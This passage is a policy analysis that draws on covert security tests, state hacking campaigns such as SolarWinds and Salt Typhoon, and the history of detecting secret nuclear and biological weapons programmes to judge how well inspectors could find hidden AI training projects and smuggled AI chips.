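The arrest rates are almost the same, although one programme used a method that does little better than guessing and the other checked names against police lists. The similarity is a coincidence, but it shows that an arrest rate is weak evidence of how well a method works. If enough people pass through a checkpoint, some will have warrants or fake documents, so stopping passengers for almost any reason will produce arrests.

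Changes in the number of arrests are no easier to interpret. German passenger numbers rose by 15% between 2024 and 2025, but arrests rose by only 2%. Perhaps the system missed more wanted people, or perhaps fewer of them flew. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how many wanted people were on the planes.

In a covert test, the testers know what there was to find, which is why the 2015 tests produced a detection rate. But testers must be able to imitate the real threat. This is easy with a dummy bomb and hard with behaviour, because a tester who faces no danger may show no fear. Covert tests are probably feasible for payments. Investigators could set up a front company, move money through it in ways that launderers use, and count how many banks file a report.

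Covert tests would suit compute monitoring unusually well because so much of it concerns physical objects. A government could have a front company buy a few hundred AI chips and install them in an undeclared building, then see whether inspectors found them and how long it took.

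## Detecting state hackers inside networks

Cybersecurity teams already test defenders with long covert intrusions. In 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US civilian government networks, broke into a federal agency without warning, using the methods of foreign state hackers. Nobody noticed for five months, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. One agency is too small a sample to estimate a detection rate, and this one had serious security failings. But the testers knew exactly when the intrusion began, which defenders rarely know about a real one.

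Broad monitoring should work better for network defence than for counter-terrorism, because an organisation can record nearly everything that happens on its own network, and a hacker who wants to steal files has to move them across it. State hacking groups still stay hidden for months or years, because they have money and skilled staff, and they can study the same security products that their victims use.

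### Known patterns and unusual behaviour

Security software looks for intruders in two main ways. Signature-based detection compares traffic with patterns from earlier attacks, such as a piece of malicious code. It works well against known threats but can't detect uncatalogued attacks. Anomaly-based detection models normal activity and flags departures from it, such as an office computer that sends huge files abroad at night. It can catch new attacks, but innocent activity is often unusual too. The National Research Council committee made the same objection to searching for terrorists in this way.

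GAO's *Information Security* (2016) audited the wider programme that includes EINSTEIN, the US government's system for monitoring traffic in and out of civilian agencies. At the time, EINSTEIN relied entirely on signatures. The programme was projected to cost $5.7 billion up to 2018, and it had 228 sensors and more than 9,000 signatures, of which about 2,300 were active at any time.

GAO's auditors checked the signatures against 489 security flaws that a public catalogue had listed in 2014 for five common programs (Adobe Acrobat, Flash, Internet Explorer, Java and Microsoft Office). The signatures provided at least some coverage for 29 of the flaws, or about 6%. Coverage ranged from 1.2% for one program to 80% for another.

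One reason was that the software for managing the signatures couldn't link them to entries in the public catalogue. Officials also said they expected agencies' own security systems to handle common flaws, and meant EINSTEIN to stop foreign states. These states often use "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed. But the officials said they had no way to identify a zero-day until somebody announced it, so EINSTEIN was weakest against the states it was meant to stop.

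Hackers use some flaws far more than others, so EINSTEIN could have caught a much larger share of real attacks than 6%, or a smaller one. GAO also checked 12 threats of the kind states pose and judged that the signatures gave reasonable coverage of eight and partial coverage of four. That is a much better result, but all 12 threats were already known.

EINSTEIN probably also caught few intrusions that agencies would otherwise have missed. Officials acknowledged that many agencies' own systems had more signatures than EINSTEIN did, though some agencies had little besides EINSTEIN. The department that ran it reported that the sensors covered 88.5% of 23 agencies' internet traffic and had identified 297 incidents in the 2014 fiscal year, but neither number measures how many intrusions it missed. Five agencies acknowledged receiving 56 alerts that year, of which they called 31 timely and useful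 and seven false alarms.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, software that large organisations use to manage their networks. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) describes how Russia's foreign intelligence service used Orion to reach SolarWinds' customers. The hackers entered SolarWinds' own network as early as January 2019 and tried out test code. In February 2020 they added a backdoor, a hidden way in, to a file that SolarWinds sent out in routine updates from late March to early June. The backdoor stayed inactive for about two weeks after installation, then contacted the hackers' servers.

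A security company found the first evidence of the SolarWinds hack in November 2020, about 22 months after the hackers entered SolarWinds' network. The hackers had been able to enter customers' networks for up to eight of those months. Nearly 18,000 customers could have received the backdoor, but SolarWinds estimated that the hackers broke into fewer than 100 of them, and a White House official said they broke into nine federal agencies. Choosing so few targets probably helped them avoid detection, because thousands of break-ins would have given many more people a chance to notice.

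EINSTEIN did not detect the SolarWinds backdoor contacting the hackers. In a letter to Sen. Ron Wyden, CISA (2021) explained that no defender yet had a pattern to search for. CISA's machine-learning tool for spotting suspicious traffic also missed the intrusions, as did commercial products that look for unusual behaviour. GAO had sensibly argued in 2016 that EINSTEIN needed anomaly detection, but SolarWinds suggests that this would not have been enough against such a careful opponent. CISA had an interest in showing that nobody else had done better, but so many victims reported nothing for months, which supports its account.

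A much cruder measure worked on some networks. CISA agreed with Wyden that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the Orion server would have neutralised the backdoor, and it had seen this happen. Such a rule stops every unapproved connection, so nobody has to recognise the intruder. CISA added that the rule might not be feasible for some agencies.

FireEye, a security company that the same hackers had broken into, made the discovery. In *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, Mandia (2021) told Congress that in late November his staff investigated an alert that a second phone had been registered to receive an employee's login codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, but the staff checked anyway and learned that the employee had not registered it. More than 100 people then worked on the case, and after exhausting nearly every other lead,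 they took apart the Orion software and found the backdoor.

The alert was weak evidence, but it took little effort to check. Finding the backdoor took skills that few organisations have. Even at FireEye, the hackers had gone unnoticed for several months, according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*. If they had left FireEye alone, the campaign might have lasted much longer. A Senate intelligence committee assessment raised concerns that the government might never have discovered it on its own, according to The Washington Times (2021).

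### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group with ties to China's Ministry of State Security. It broke into American phone and internet companies to collect phone records and spy on politicians and officials, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. News outlets first reported the intrusions in early October 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025). By then the campaign had probably been running for one to two years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Salt Typhoon breach was first detected on federal networks, CISA head says* (2025). Cybersecurity Dive, citing US officials, also gives two years as the upper limit.

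CISA had already come across the group on federal networks but had mistaken it for a separate campaign with a different name. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, wrote in *Strengthening America’s Resilience Against the PRC Cyber Threats* that this finding, together with tips from industry, allowed law enforcement to obtain copies of servers the hackers had rented. The servers showed how broad the campaign was, so officials could tell companies that they were probably victims. Easterly was describing her own agency's work, but her account doesn't flatter CISA much, since its staff hadn't understood what they had found.

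Easterly also wrote that Chinese hackers were largely exploiting known product defects. That weakens officials' defence of EINSTEIN, because if state hackers often use old flaws, the gaps that GAO found in 2016 mattered more than the officials thought.

The number of known victims grew as people looked for them. In January 2025 officials spoke of nine American telecoms companies. By August 2026 hundreds of companies were known to be compromised, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). The article mainly covers an exception, T-Mobile, whose security staff spent months in 2024 searching for suspicious activity and found the intruders early enough to avoid a wide breach. The company's security chief and three colleagues then went to a data centre in Washington state and cut the compromised system's cable.

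### How long intruders stay

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates break-ins for its clients and publishes yearly figures on "dwell time", the number of days an intruder is present before anyone notices. The median was 146 days in 2015, 10 in 2023 and 11 in 2024, according to a news report on Fixed Intel. It rose to 14 days in 2025.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives much longer detection times for spies. The median was 122 days in espionage cases, and the same in cases of North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that hackers install on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software, went undetected for 393 days on average.

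The median can fall because ransomware makes up more of the cases, so its fall since 2015 doesn't show that defenders have become ten times better at finding spies. Criminals who lock up a company's files for ransom have to announce themselves, and attackers informed the victim in 44% of ransomware cases in 2025. Suppose one year's caseload has 60 espionage cases that each lasted 122 days and 40 ransomware cases that each lasted five. The median is 122 days. If ransomware cases double the next year and nothing else changes, the median falls to five days, although spies stay hidden just as long.

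Intrusions are missing from the data until someone finds them. If defenders found only 40 of every 100 espionage intrusions, the typical intrusion would never be found, but the published median could still be 122 days. Start dates are also uncertain, because some intruders delete the records that would show when they arrived, and many organisations keep logs for only 90 days.

The figures also cover only Mandiant's own investigations, so they may miss small break-ins that companies handle themselves and victims who can't afford an outside investigator. Mandiant sells security services and could gain from alarming people, but a median that has fallen by about 90% in a decade is unlikely to alarm them.

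CISA's covert test doesn't have the problem of missing cases. It went undetected for five months, somewhat longer than Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage, which suggests that the median isn't much too high for a skilled intruder. In 122 days, a thousand H100s could complete about five training runs at the draft treaty's limit. A government could steal a copy of a finished AI model in far less time.

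### Learning from somebody else's discovery

In 2025, victims found 52% of the break-ins that Mandiant investigated. They learned of another 34% from outside organisations and the remaining 14% from the attackers.

Mandia said the SolarWinds victims did not know hackers were inside until law enforcement or a company such as FireEye or Microsoft told them. On 13 December 2020 FireEye published "indicators", technical traces that others could use to recognise the same campaign. It also worked with Microsoft and the web company GoDaddy to trigger a feature in the backdoor that shut it down, but this did not remove hackers who had already moved deeper into a network.

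EINSTEIN then became useful because it had stored flow records, which, like phone records, show which computers communicated but not the content. CISA searched them for the published indicators and found suspicious traffic at a handful of agencies. Matt Hartman, a CISA official, argued in Federal News Network's *How CISA limited the impact of the SolarWinds attack* that without EINSTEIN some departments might still not have known they were victims. CISA had also ordered agencies with affected versions of Orion to examine their own systems, so some would have found out anyway.

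This is stronger evidence for storing records than the NSA's phone programme produced. In the NSA cases, the FBI could usually get the same information from a phone company once it had a suspect's number, but an agency that had thrown away its own traffic records could not get a copy from anyone else.

Many agencies would have had trouble repeating the search. In August 2023 only three of 23 agencies had met the government's highest standard for keeping logs, and GAO reported that 17 were still at the level called "not effective". Standard 90-day logs would cover less than a quarter of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion, so *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) advises companies to keep logs far longer. Chip makers would similarly need to keep their sales records for longer than a secret project is likely to last.

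Sharing information about hackers is often harder than searching for them. Mandia told Congress that companies fear lawsuits and a falling share price if they disclose a breach, and proposed confidential reporting like the scheme that lets American pilots report safety problems. Governments also withhold information. In June 2022 a report for CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks, and the agency kept it from the public for four years, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). Wyden believes that publishing the report in 2022 would have given Congress time to prevent the hacks. But two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one of the reported weaknesses only for early reconnaissance and got in another way.

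Publishing indicators also shows hackers what to change. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that breaks into power, water and communications networks, had been active since mid-2021 when Microsoft and several governments exposed it on 24 May 2023 (Bamber and Shelley, 2026, *Major Cyber Incident*). *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that after the crackdown, the group built a new network of hacked devices to disguise where its attacks came from. The group kept replacing the devices, so a list of their addresses would soon have been out of date. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group used the network to enter hundreds of critical infrastructure networks.

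Researchers at Lumen, a large internet carrier, revealed this second network in October 2026 (Zorz, 2026, *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network*). A carrier can see traffic between many networks, so it may still be able to spot hackers who have fooled one victim's security software. But Lumen was one of Salt Typhoon's victims, so independent observers need checking too.

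An inspectorate that found a hidden data centre would have to decide how much to publish about its methods. Publishing them would help other countries search their own records, but it would also teach owners of other hidden data centres what to avoid. The case for publishing is stronger for data centres than for hacking, because an owner cannot replace a data centre as quickly as Volt Typhoon replaced its hacked devices.

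## Finding secret nuclear and biological weapons programmes

A government that wants a secret nuclear bomb needs unusual materials, special machines and at least several hundred people. These are much harder to replace than a network of hijacked devices, which a hacker can rebuild within weeks. Intelligence agencies have searched for secret nuclear programmes since the 1940s. Their record is probably the closest parallel to a search for secret AI projects, because governments with large budgets were hiding the programmes and knew others were looking.

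The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body, carries out nuclear inspections. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and sign a safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A 1972 convention bans biological weapons, but it provides for no routine inspections, and there is no equivalent inspectorate.

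### What inspectors can measure

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant then separates it from the used fuel. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope U-235 in uranium, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Under a safeguards agreement, a government declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and inspectors check the declaration.

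Much of the checking is material accounting, which resembles a bank audit. The US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, part of a 2005 study, gives the example of a plant that turns 1,000 kg of natural uranium into 4 kg of highly enriched uranium and 996 kg of waste. The natural uranium contains 7.1 kg of U-235, of which 3.6 kg goes into the product and 3.5 kg into the waste. If the owner hides 1 kg of the product and declares only 3 kg, the declared product contains 2.7 kg of U-235 and the waste should contain the other 4.4 kg. An inspector who measures the waste and finds only 3.5 kg knows that 0.9 kg of U-235 is unaccounted for.

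Measurements have errors, and a country can hide material within the margin of error. Suppose a country has 100 tons of bomb material and inspectors can estimate the total to within 2 tons, with 95% confidence. They accuse the country only if its declaration falls below that range. An honest country would be accused 2.5% of the time. A country that hid 0.4 tons would be accused 6% of the time, so hiding that much adds little risk. The risk rises to 50% for 2 tons and 97.5% for 4 tons.

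The National Academies committee thought the error in accounting for nuclear material was unlikely to be below 2% for plutonium and 4% for highly enriched uranium. It judged that Russia and the United States could each confidently hide enough material from this accounting for several hundred weapons. Britain, France and China could hide enough for one or two dozen, and Pakistan, Israel and India enough for one or two at most. These figures cover accounting alone, and an informant could still expose a stockpile that fell within the margin of error.

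South Africa shows how well nuclear accounting can work when a country cooperates. It built six bombs, dismantled them, and in 1993 gave the IAEA a full history of the programme and a list of the people involved. Inspectors used the enrichment plant's records to recalculate its output day by day. The result matched the declaration to within 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, which was about 5% of the stock but still roughly the amount the IAEA considers enough for a first bomb. Measuring all 370 tons of uranium waste would have narrowed the gap, but the IAEA decided the extra confidence would not justify the expense.

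Environmental sampling can find undeclared nuclear activity. An inspector wipes a wall or a tank with filter paper, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in any particles on it. The results can show how far uranium was enriched or when plutonium was separated. Sampling works very well at sites inspectors can enter, but much less well at a distance. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that sensors could pick up more than 100 km away. An IAEA expert group estimated that 26 stations would probably detect a secret reprocessing plant in the parts of the Middle East most able to support one. A centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year would release only 0.01 to 1 gram of uranium, and the same 26 stations could detect such a plant in only a tiny fraction of the region.

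Satellites have a similar weakness, because some weapons facilities are hard to tell apart from civilian sites. A reactor that made enough plutonium for ten bombs a year would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city. A centrifuge plant enriching uranium for as many bombs would need about 10,000 square metres of floor and 300 kilowatts of power, like many ordinary commercial buildings. Finished weapons are even harder to find, because a house-sized building could hold hundreds of them and their radiation is detectable only within about 100 metres.

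The committee therefore thought that informants were the surest way to find a hidden stockpile. Informants are even more useful for finding factories, which need more people. South Africa's secret programme employed about 1,000 people, and never more than 300 at once. If each of 300 people had a one in 1,000 chance of talking to a foreign government each year, the chance that at least one would talk would be about 26% a year and 78% over five years. With 30 people, it would be 3% a year.

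Procurement tracking, which follows purchases of special steel, magnets, pumps and other parts, can reveal a programme before its factory exists. But it requires some knowledge of who the suppliers are, and smugglers use front companies and false labels to disguise them.

### What changed after Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked material that governments had declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment elsewhere in the complex. On the second day of the 1991 Gulf War, US defence officials said that air strikes had crippled Iraq's small nuclear programme. Later analysis found that the programme was much larger and less damaged than they had said, according to RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016).

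After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq far wider powers. The inspectors found that Iraq had been enriching uranium with giant electromagnets, a method other countries had given up as wasteful. Analysts looking for centrifuges could easily have overlooked it. A country that cannot buy the best equipment may use something older, and an AI developer without the newest chips could likewise use older ones.

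In 1997 the IAEA's member states agreed on the Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its safeguards agreement. Countries that adopt it must also declare places without nuclear material, such as uranium mines and workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also visit other locations, usually at 24 hours' notice, to take samples and examine shipping records. The protocol is voluntary, so the countries with the most to hide can refuse it.

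Iran shows both its value and its limits. The protocol let inspectors visit three undeclared Iranian sites in 2019 and 2020, and they found man-made uranium particles at all three (IAEA, 2025). The agency later concluded that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s and had stored material or contaminated equipment from it at one site, Turquzabad, until 2018 (The Jakarta Post, *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran*, 2025). The samples were strong evidence, but they came more than 15 years after the main activity. An archive of Iranian nuclear documents that Israel stole in 2018 also helped the inspectors choose where to look. Iran argued in its reply, the *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, that there was no evidence of diversion to military use.

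Monitoring also depends on how early governments must declare new facilities. Under the IAEA's original rule, a government had to report a new facility 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A later rule requires a report as soon as the government decides to build. Iran stopped following the later rule in February 2021, when it also stopped applying the Additional Protocol. An AI law that required owners to report a data centre only when the chips began running would let them finish the building in secret.

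### Ten programmes and what exposed them

The table gives approximate dates for ten programmes. Detection time runs from the start of the hidden activity to the first strong evidence of it abroad.

| Programme | Began | Exposed | Detection time | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, Dimona reactor | 1958 | 1960 | about 2 years | Intelligence: aerial photographs and reports from abroad |
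| Soviet Union, biological weapons | 1973 | 1989 | about 16 years | A person: a defector |
| South Africa, nuclear bombs | 1974 | 1977 | about 3 years | Intelligence: a Soviet satellite spotted a test site |
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | about 9 years | A person: a defector, whose account inspectors confirmed |
| North Korea, plutonium separation | 1989 | 1992 | about 3 years | Routine monitoring: inspectors' samples |
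| Libya, uranium enrichment | 1995 | 2003 | about 8 years | Intelligence: penetration of a smuggling network |
| North Korea, uranium enrichment | late 1990s | 2002 | about 5 years | Intelligence: evidence of purchases |
| Iran, Natanz enrichment plant | 2000 | 2002 | about 2 years | People: an Iranian opposition group |
| Syria, reactor | 2001 | 2007 | about 6 years | Intelligence: photographs from inside the building |
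| Iran, Fordow enrichment plant | 2006 | 2009 | about 3 years | Intelligence: American, British and French |

Intelligence agencies exposed six of the ten programmes in the table, people who came forward exposed three, and routine monitoring exposed one. The median detection time is about four years. This is probably an underestimate for secret programmes in general, since the table leaves out any that nobody has found.

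Several of the detection times also depend on what counts as discovery. Iran began working on centrifuges in 1985, so the programme behind Natanz was about 17 years old when the opposition group exposed the plant. The Soviet satellite revealed that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test, but South Africa went on to build six bombs, and the world learned of them only when its president announced in March 1993 that they no longer existed. Fordow's time is shorter if discovery means detection by intelligence agencies, because Western agencies had been watching the site for some time before their governments disclosed it.

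North Korea's plutonium programme is the one case where routine inspection succeeded. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single batch, but the inspectors' samples pointed to several batches over several years. North Korea had let the inspectors in, apparently without knowing how much they could learn from a smear of dust. The United States had already identified a suspected reprocessing plant from satellite images, so the inspectors also knew which declaration to doubt. North Korea then refused them access to two suspected waste sites. Early detection gave other governments 14 years to respond, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

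North Korea's enrichment programme was harder to locate. American officials accused the country of secret enrichment in 2002, mainly because of what it had been buying. Outsiders first saw a working centrifuge hall in 2010, when North Korea showed one to visiting American scientists.

Syria disguised a nuclear reactor as an ordinary square building in the desert, and the disguise held through about six years of construction. US analysts noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was for. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside, and it bombed the site that September. The case is a counterexample to the National Academies committee's claim that plutonium production is practically impossible to hide. The committee may still be right about running reactors, because heat would probably have revealed this one once it was operating.

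The Soviet biological programme lasted longest and was among the largest. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes disguised as civilian vaccine and drug research centres. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, was the first senior insider to describe the whole programme to the West.

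Pasechnik's late arrival shows the risk of relying on informants. Even if the programme had employed only 10,000 people over its first 16 years, about 160 insiders would have talked at the rate assumed above of one in 1,000 a year. The Soviet government restricted travel, punished disloyalty and told most workers only what they needed to know, so the true rate was hundreds of times lower. A company in an open country could not easily do the same, but a government running a secret AI project might.

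### How accurate the intelligence agencies were

The National Academies committee reviewed the American record on ten countries' nuclear programmes in some detail and six more briefly. It concluded that in every known case US intelligence had learned of the programme relatively early and well before the country had a working device. That conclusion leaves out undiscovered programmes, and learning that a country is trying to build a bomb is much easier than finding the factory. The committee counted Israel and Iraq as successes, although in January 1961 a US intelligence committee had produced a post-mortem on the failure to detect Israel's programme in good time.

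RAND's study, a doctoral dissertation about long-term deception, draws a bleaker lesson from Iraq, South Africa and India. In each case, US officials knew that the country wanted nuclear weapons and might be able to build them, but not how far the work had got. They first learned of India's May 1998 test from CNN. Each government had run a coordinated deception effort that involved thousands of people over several years. Three striking failures cannot show how often deception succeeds, but they show that the same programme can count as a success by the committee's standard and a failure by RAND's.

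In a more systematic study, Miller (2021) checked close to 200 American assessments, written between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries would seek nuclear weapons. Close to 80% proved correct. An assessment counted as correct if it put the odds above 50% and the country sought nuclear weapons within the forecast period, usually ten years, or if it put the odds below 50% and the country did not. The study's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* shows that accuracy rose from 39% in 1957 to 92% in 1960. Most of the early errors were false alarms about countries such as West Germany and Japan, and Miller attributes the improvement to analysts learning from them.

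These forecasts are better evidence about reading intentions than about finding hidden programmes. Of the 199 assessments, 75 concerned West Germany, Japan, Sweden, Canada and Italy, none of which built a bomb. The most relevant country is Israel, which was hiding its programme from the United States. Nine of the 11 assessments of Israel in the appendix were correct, but accuracy on Israel fell after 1958 while overall accuracy was rising. Miller also had to leave out 54 assessments that could not be wrong because they used words like "could" or "might".

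Alex Bollfrass compared how well American, British and German agencies tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He reported in Good Authority, a political science publication, that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while continental European ones were wrong about half the time. High accuracy is easier when most countries are not building bombs, so the errors are more informative than the overall accuracy rate. He also reported that since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress had been ten times as common as overestimates.

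Bollfrass also found that intelligence estimates were better where IAEA inspections were stricter, apparently because inspectors at declared sites make secret work nearby harder to conceal. Miller similarly found that a civil nuclear energy programme makes a parallel weapons programme more likely to be detected. But Bollfrass found that agencies did worse at judging large and complex programmes and those that relied heavily on imports, which is surprising because imports leave a trail. British and American intelligence watched A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's centrifuge smuggling, from early in his career and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Chip tracking could fail in the same way if officials see the purchases but misjudge what the buyer can do with them.

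In 2014 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, warned that the country was not yet organised or fully equipped to monitor the spread of nuclear weapons. It thought methods designed for checking arms treaties would not be enough against small hidden programmes, and it urged the government to borrow counter-terrorism methods, including analysis of very large data sets. The board based its advice on expert judgement and gave no detection rate. The counter-terrorism record is also less encouraging than the board hoped, because bulk phone records almost never led to an unknown suspect.

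### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

The most damaging error of recent decades was a false positive. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and had biological weapons. Their evidence for the nuclear claim included aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies thought were for centrifuges. Energy Department specialists correctly thought the tubes were more likely for rockets. Informants have exposed several real programmes, but much of the biological claim came from an informant who had invented his account of mobile weapons laboratories, an Iraqi in Germany codenamed Curveball.

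Inspectors had meanwhile returned to Iraq. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, and its head told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later. Their own investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and found no stockpile of biological weapons.

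Bayes' theorem gives some idea of how much the inspections should have changed people's minds. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 70% chance that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and that the inspections had an 80% chance of finding it if it existed. After the inspections found nothing, the analyst's estimate should have fallen to about 32%. Some officials instead treated the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment, partly because Iraq had hidden a large programme from inspectors in the 1980s. Under that reasoning, a clean inspection can never reduce suspicion.

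The Iraq War killed nearly 4,500 American service members and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and cost the United States around $800 billion in direct spending. The Bush administration had other motives for the war, so the intelligence error was not its only cause. Even so, the war shows why Bollfrass's ratio is a poor guide to policy on its own. Agencies miss weapons programmes far more often than they raise false alarms, but a government that acts on a false alarm can do enormous harm.

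### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Iran is the best current test of what inspectors know after they lose access. Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors that month for safety, and in July an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had about 9,875 kg of enriched uranium when the bombing began. This included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material directly, and the agency estimated the rest from operating records. If all 440.9 kg were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of U-235, enough for about ten bombs.

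Nobody outside Iran can now confirm where that uranium is. The IAEA says it has lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record from seals, cameras and visits that shows material has not moved. Its guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the agency and Western governments believe most of the uranium survived the bombing. In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it. Commercial satellite images also showed activity at the bombed enrichment plants in Natanz and Fordow, but the agency could not tell its purpose without going inside, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

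Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, but that the IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, so they do not know how many centrifuges Iran has or could install somewhere else.

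For several months after the 2025 strikes, Iran admitted inspectors to sites that had not been hit. It stopped when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Since then the agency has inspected only the Bushehr power station, most recently from 12 to 15 September. Bushehr's reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, so it is the least worrying part of the programme. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, including the three Bushehr units, and the agency told its board in June that it could not verify the status of the other 19.

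*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran to let inspectors return to the bombed sites. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced American threats of another attack, but repeated its commitment to resume safeguards once conditions allowed. It also objected to a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief ruled out inspections as long as the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes, Press TV reported in *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026).

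The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that inspectors knew were running. It also left the inspectors knowing less about the uranium stockpile, which is small enough to move by truck. Governments that enforced an AI treaty by bombing a data centre might also lose information, because the owner could respond by expelling the inspectors who were counting the remaining chips.

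### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like a weapons programme, a large AI project needs specialised equipment from a few suppliers, a building with unusual power and cooling, and skilled staff. Larger projects are easier to find. The secret centrifuge plant in the National Academies example would use about 300 kilowatts, enough to run about 200 H100s at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling. Those chips would take nearly four months to reach the draft treaty's training limit. A thousand H100s would reach it much sooner but draw almost five times as much power as the centrifuge plant. Finding sites of this size with satellites and power records is a separate problem from inspecting them once found.

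The accounting could also work, in part. Chips have serial numbers, so inspectors could compare factory output with the chips they find, as they did with South Africa's uranium. Counting chips would be easier than measuring uranium, because a chip is either present or missing. The difficulty is the size of the legal market. If a country had two million chips and inspectors could account for all but 1% of them, the missing 20,000 could do the forbidden training run in little more than a day. Some of those chips would be broken, resold or lost in bad records, and inspectors would have to find out which, partly by inspecting the buyers.

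Environmental sampling has no real equivalent in AI monitoring. Uranium particles from an enrichment plant can stay on a wall for years and show what the owner did there. A chip used for a forbidden training run looks the same afterwards as one used to recommend films, and its owner can delete the logs and the model. Inspectors who arrived late at an Iranian site could still collect evidence, but at a data centre they would need records made during the training run that the owner could not alter.

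Nuclear inspectors also deal with few facilities and a stable technology. Iran has one of the most closely watched nuclear programmes in the world, and it has declared only 22 facilities. There are thousands of data centres, and most of their work is work that nobody wants to ban. The amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb has hardly changed since 1945, while better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. A computing-power threshold that catches dangerous projects this year may miss them in two years.

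Detection times also look worse for AI. The median detection time of four years was often short enough in the nuclear cases, because building a plant and producing the material also took several years. In four years, a thousand H100s could finish more than 60 training runs at the treaty's limit. The better historical match for AI research may therefore be the Soviet biological programme, which used ordinary laboratory equipment and hid behind legitimate work. In January 1991, after Pasechnik's defection, British and American specialists visited four of its institutes. They saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, but their hosts had cleaned the laboratories and denied everything. Russia's president did not admit to the programme until 1992. Inspectors at an AI laboratory could face similar denials, so they would need the right to question staff in private and to read records of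 how the chips had been used.

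## Tracking AI chips and inspecting their buyers

Governments already track some AI hardware, and smugglers earn large sums by evading them. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, so there are now about four years of evidence on how well this works against organised concealment. Enforcement is harder than it would be under a treaty because China has not agreed to the rules and selling controlled chips is legal there, but it is also easier because American officials mostly need to know where the chips are, not what they are used for.

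### How the checks work

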